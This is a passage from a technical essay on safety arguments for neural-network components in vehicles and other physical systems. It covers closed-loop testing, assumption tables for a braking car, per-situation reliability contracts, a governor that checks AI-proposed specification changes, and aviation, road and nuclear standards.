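Engineers often test a network by replaying recorded images and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. The network's commands do not affect the recorded images, but in a real car, a correction changes the speed and position, and therefore every image that follows. The constrained component can then reach situations that appear in neither the training data nor the replay test.

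Huriot and colleagues had this problem with their simulated car. They trained the safety score on journeys driven by the original controller, but the filter took the car to other states, where the score was less accurate. In the braking example, the training recordings come from good drivers, who rarely brake fully at the last moment. When the filter orders full braking, the front of the car dips and the camera points lower than in almost any recording, so the network may make an error on the next image.

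Suppose the network fails on 0.01% of the replayed images but on 1% of those taken just after a correction. If the car spends 2% of its time in that situation, the overall failure rate is about 0.03%, three times the rate on replayed images. Testing the network and the filter separately would not reveal this increase.

Bensalem and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse and test the whole system as well as the learned component. In a closed-loop test, the network, filter, brakes and surroundings affect one another, and each journey counts as one trial. Engineers can run many such journeys in simulation, but the results apply to real driving only if the simulated images and vehicle behaviour are close enough to the real ones.

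To check whether failures are more common just after the filter makes a correction, engineers can record the failure rate for those periods separately. If it is much higher than at other times, they can add images from those periods to the training data. The retrained network will trigger the filter in different places, so they have to run the closed-loop test again.

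## Reviewing the finished safety argument

Before a constrained component goes into service, a reviewer outside the development team usually has to accept or reject it. The reviewer receives proofs, test results and a description of the system. Because the proofs are about mathematical models, the reviewer must mainly check the assumptions that connect those models to the real machine.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this connection as a formula. Let m be the model, x the data and trained networks that the developers used before deployment, w the real system and e the conditions it operates in. Then

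(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G).

Ĝ is the guarantee that the developers proved on the model, A is the set of assumptions, and G is the guarantee for the real system. In the braking example, Ĝ means that the gap between the car and the obstacle never reaches zero in the equations, and G means that the real car does not hit the obstacle. A includes the braking figure and the limit on errors in the estimated gap. If an assumption is false, the car may still stop in time, but the proof no longer gives the reviewer a reason to expect it.

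Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if some observation could show it to be false. "At most two of any ten successive measurements are missing" qualifies because the car can count the missing measurements, but "the environment behaves reasonably" does not.

### Which assumptions researchers state

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on machines in which software controls a physical process. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about run-time assurance. The survey extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in three steps:

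1. The researchers marked every passage that stated or implied a guarantee, an assumption, or the consequence of an assumption failing. They also tried to write each assumption as a formula.
2. They developed 14 labels for assumptions and nine for guarantees, merging and splitting them until every passage fitted. One assumption could have several labels.
3. They grouped the assumption labels into four categories and counted which assumptions supported which guarantees.

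Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. More than half of the assumption labels (53.8%) concerned the model, for example its mathematical form or how faithfully it represents the machine. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, although missing an obstacle is an obvious cause of accidents.

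Papers also rarely made explicit assumptions about how neural networks behave. Most treated a network as a generic function, perhaps a smooth one. If a guarantee based on that treatment fails in practice, nobody can tell whether the network's properties were responsible.

The percentages depend on human judgment, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broad label for system abstraction may have absorbed some assumptions about sensors or networks. Researchers may also leave assumptions out of a paper to save space, so the survey does not show what industrial safety arguments contain. But a developer who uses a theorem from this literature will often have to work out the perception assumptions, and the reviewer should ask for them.

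### An assumption list for the braking car

A reviewer can ask for a table with one row for each assumption. Each row should give the evidence for the assumption, the run-time check that would show it to be false, and the system's response.

For the braking car, three of the assumptions fit into one formula. Suppose the car is travelling at speed v, full braking delivers at least b, the estimated gap is at most r metres too long, and a new command arrives every T seconds. If the car coasts for one period and then brakes fully, it covers vT + v²/(2b) metres. It may therefore coast only if the estimated gap is at least

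vT + v²/(2b) + r.

At 20 m/s, with b = 5.5 m/s², r = 2 m and T = 0.5 s, the required distance is 10 + 36.4 + 2 = 48.4 m. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s² and a perfect estimate, 43.3 m was enough.

| Assumption | Evidence | Run-time check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking delivers at least 5.5 m/s² | Tests with worn brakes and on wet roads | Compare commanded and measured braking | Use the lower figure and reduce the top speed |
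| The estimated gap is at most 2 m too long | Calibration journeys with laser measurements | Compare the estimate with radar | Use the shorter gap |
| A new command arrives every 0.5 s | Analysis of the slowest possible calculation | Timer in the brake controller | Brake fully |
| The car detects every obstacle at least 50 m ahead | Detection tests in each kind of weather | Record the distance at first detection | Reduce the top speed |
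| The obstacle is stationary | Restriction to suitable routes | Check whether the gap shrinks faster than the car moves | Brake fully and report the event |

The formula also shows that the timing assumption matters most. The car needs another 3.6 m if the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², and another metre if the estimate is 3 m too long instead of 2 m. If one command fails to arrive and the car coasts for another half second, it needs another 10 m. From an estimated gap of 48.4 m, it could then hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, even though the brakes and the estimate were within their limits. However, timing accounted for less than 6% of the labels in the survey.

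This failure is easy to prevent. If the brake controller starts full braking after 0.5 s without a new command, the car does what the formula assumes. The timer must not run on the computer that calculates the commands, because if that computer crashed, the timer could stop too.

The reviewer should also ask which errors each check would miss. Instead of installing a radar, the developers might check that the estimated gap shrinks by the distance the wheels have covered. This would catch a sudden jump in the estimate, but not an estimate that is always 4 m too long. The braking check reveals little while the car brakes only gently. If no check can give a warning in time, the developers need a more pessimistic figure or a narrower operational domain.

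### Updating the evidence in use

Some evidence arrives only after the safety argument has been approved. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, concludes that assurance has to continue during operation because uncertainty arises then as well as during development and testing.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose contracts that engineers update separately for each situation. They divide the operational domain by conditions such as weather and time of day. For each combination, the contract's guarantee is an estimate of how often the network succeeds, together with a measure of how little evidence supports it. After n trials with k successes, these are

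estimate = (k + 2a)/(n + 2) and uncertainty = 2/(n + 2),

where a is the success rate assumed before any trials, normally 0.5. The data can come from a network running in shadow mode, which means that it processes real images but has no influence on the car.

The system may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns rain a probability of 80% and the network misses a pedestrian, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. It also calculates an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

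In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the true success rates. Herd and colleagues then tested an object detector on labelled road images, counting each person in an image as one trial.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
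| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

A reviewer who saw only the overall figure would miss the poor result in fog. With the separate figures, the reviewer could exclude fog from the operational domain or demand more tests in fog. The weighted overall estimate was also 65.3%, but its uncertainty was 21 times as high as when the researchers simply pooled all the images.

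The method is vulnerable to wrong situation labels, which appear to create false confidence about rare situations. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-weather evidence into the fog category and concluded that such mistakes mainly make the situations look alike, without creating false confidence. But by their formula, filing 1% of the clear-daytime results under fog raises the estimate for fog from 25% to about 51% and cuts the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. Filing 10% there raises the estimate to 63% and cuts the uncertainty to 0.004. Engineers should therefore check the labels of rare situations by hand.

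The method also gives old results as much weight as new ones. Suppose a damaged camera reduces the detection rate in clear daylight from 65% to 40%. After another 500 people, the estimate would still be 62%. Herd and colleagues leave discounting old evidence to future work, but a separate count of recent results would reveal the drop much sooner. In real operation, the method can count a missed person as a failure only if the miss is detected some other way, such as by a second sensor or later human review.

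### What a change invalidates

After an ordinary software update, engineers identify the parts the change affects and retest them, but this does not work for a retrained network. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. Any change to the data or the training process is therefore likely to require completely revalidating the network.

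A constraint outside the network limits how much of the whole argument the developers have to repeat.

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained driving network | Proof of the safety filter, brake tests | Failure counts, proofs about the network, limit on gap errors, tests of the whole car |
| Retrained perception network | Proof of the safety filter, brake tests | Detection tests, limit on gap errors, tests of the whole car |
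| New brakes or tyres | Derivation of the formula, timing analysis | Braking figure, tests of the whole car |
| New constraint | Brake tests, accuracy of the perception network | Derivation, proof of the filter, proofs that the network obeys the constraint, tests of the whole car |

The limit on gap errors appears in the first row because the developers measured it on the old driving network's journeys.

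### Specifications revised by AI

A specification can stop fitting when the system's behaviour changes. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, studies what happens if an AI system is allowed to propose a new one. Each specification in the study requires event B to follow event A within a certain time in at least a certain share of cases. For example, a hospital might require staff to respond to at least 90% of low-oxygen alarms within three time units.

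A conventional program, the governor, decides whether to accept a proposal. The designers first mark parts of the specification that no revision may change, and they fix the permitted time limits and success rates. If a proposal respects these limits, the governor collects new cases, which the AI could not have seen when it made the proposal. After q cases it calculates the lower bound

observed success rate − √(ln(1/δ_q)/(2q)), with δ_q = 6δ/(π²q²).

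The values of δ_q for all sample sizes add up to δ, so the governor can check the result after every case without raising the total error probability above δ. Repeated checking makes an ordinary test more likely to accept a proposal wrongly. In one simulation with a true success rate of 89.9% and a required rate of 90%, a standard test run after every case wrongly accepted the proposal in 190 of 1,000 runs, while the governor's bound never did.

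A good overall success rate can hide failures in the most critical cases. Lanotte simulated 30,000 alarms, about 10% of them critical, and the AI proposed extending the time limit from three units to eight. Staff then met the limit for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. A governor that checked only the overall rate accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, while one that also required a 90% success rate for critical alarms never accepted it. The AI received no data on the critical alarms' success rate, so its proposal was not an attempt to deceive.

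This protection requires a lot of data. With the study's settings, the governor needs at least 928 critical alarms with no failures to confirm a 90% success rate. If only 1% of alarms are critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms in total.

Each alarm is recorded with the specification that applied when it occurred, so a later revision cannot reclassify a failure as a success. The statistical bound covers alarms collected before the revision takes effect, and it applies to later alarms only if conditions remain stable.

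The test also cannot show that eight time units is soon enough for the patient, so designers must use medical knowledge to set the permitted limits. Similarly, they should not relax the braking constraint just because a car often violates it without crashing, since the constraint is based on stopping distance, not on how the car usually behaves.

### What standards and regulators require

In aviation, the planned standard AS6983 comes from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) shows that the committee had renumbered it ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe, and aimed to publish it in June 2026. A draft was open for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming in August 2026, so it had apparently missed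 its target. Developers who cite it should therefore state which draft or edition they used. EUROCAE also planned a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning.

Christensen and colleagues describe guidance already published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Developers must quantify how well the network generalises beyond its training data, verify the network against formal requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout the operational domain, including in rare cases. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

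ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the main document on AI safety for road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, more quickly than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and covers an AI system's safety argument, training data, testing and monitoring in operation.

The ONR published Adelard's report in March 2026. It contains recommendations from a contractor, not binding policy. Adelard concludes that developers cannot currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional technology. It therefore recommends one of three arguments:

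- The rest of the system can tolerate any failure of the AI component.
- Other components or people prevent the failure from causing harm.
- The AI component prevents more serious risks than it creates.

In each case, British law also requires the operator to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard suggests starting with AI components that control something limited, such as a single valve. It says components that keep learning in operation are unlikely to be justifiable unless the system can tolerate anything they might do. It also warns against treating a network's confidence score as a probability.

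### Can a constraint reduce the evidence required about the network?

The main disagreement is about how much evidence developers still need about the network itself once a constraint is in place. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net like theirs for aircraft collision avoidance can make even a very poor network safe. Adelard accepts a similar argument for AI systems that propose designs. If conventional software can check every design before anyone uses it, a high failure rate may be acceptable, since one good design is enough.

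One objection is that a constraint covers only some of the ways a network can fail. Adelard points out that a random number generator with bounded outputs would also avoid an immediate hazard. Safe bounds alone therefore do not justify using AI, and developers must still show that the network is better than a conventional alternative. EASA also requires evidence about the trained network.

The safety net is a special case because it relies on a table of correct answers. The constraint on a camera network usually relies on a fallback that carries some risk, so the amount of evidence should depend on how dangerous that fallback is.

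Suppose the reviewer allows the driving network's errors to cause at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, and the filter responds to each serious error with full braking. If one emergency stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the network may cause at most 10⁻⁴ emergency stops per hour. The developers can show this with about 30,000 hours of driving without such a stop. Without the filter, they would need about 30 million hours without a collision. The filter's own failures need a separate allowance.

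If the fallback were harmless, the developers would need evidence about the driving network only to show that it is useful. If every emergency stop caused a collision, the constraint would not reduce the required evidence. Either way, they would still need the same evidence about a perception network that supplies the filter with the gap, because the filter cannot correct an error in its input.
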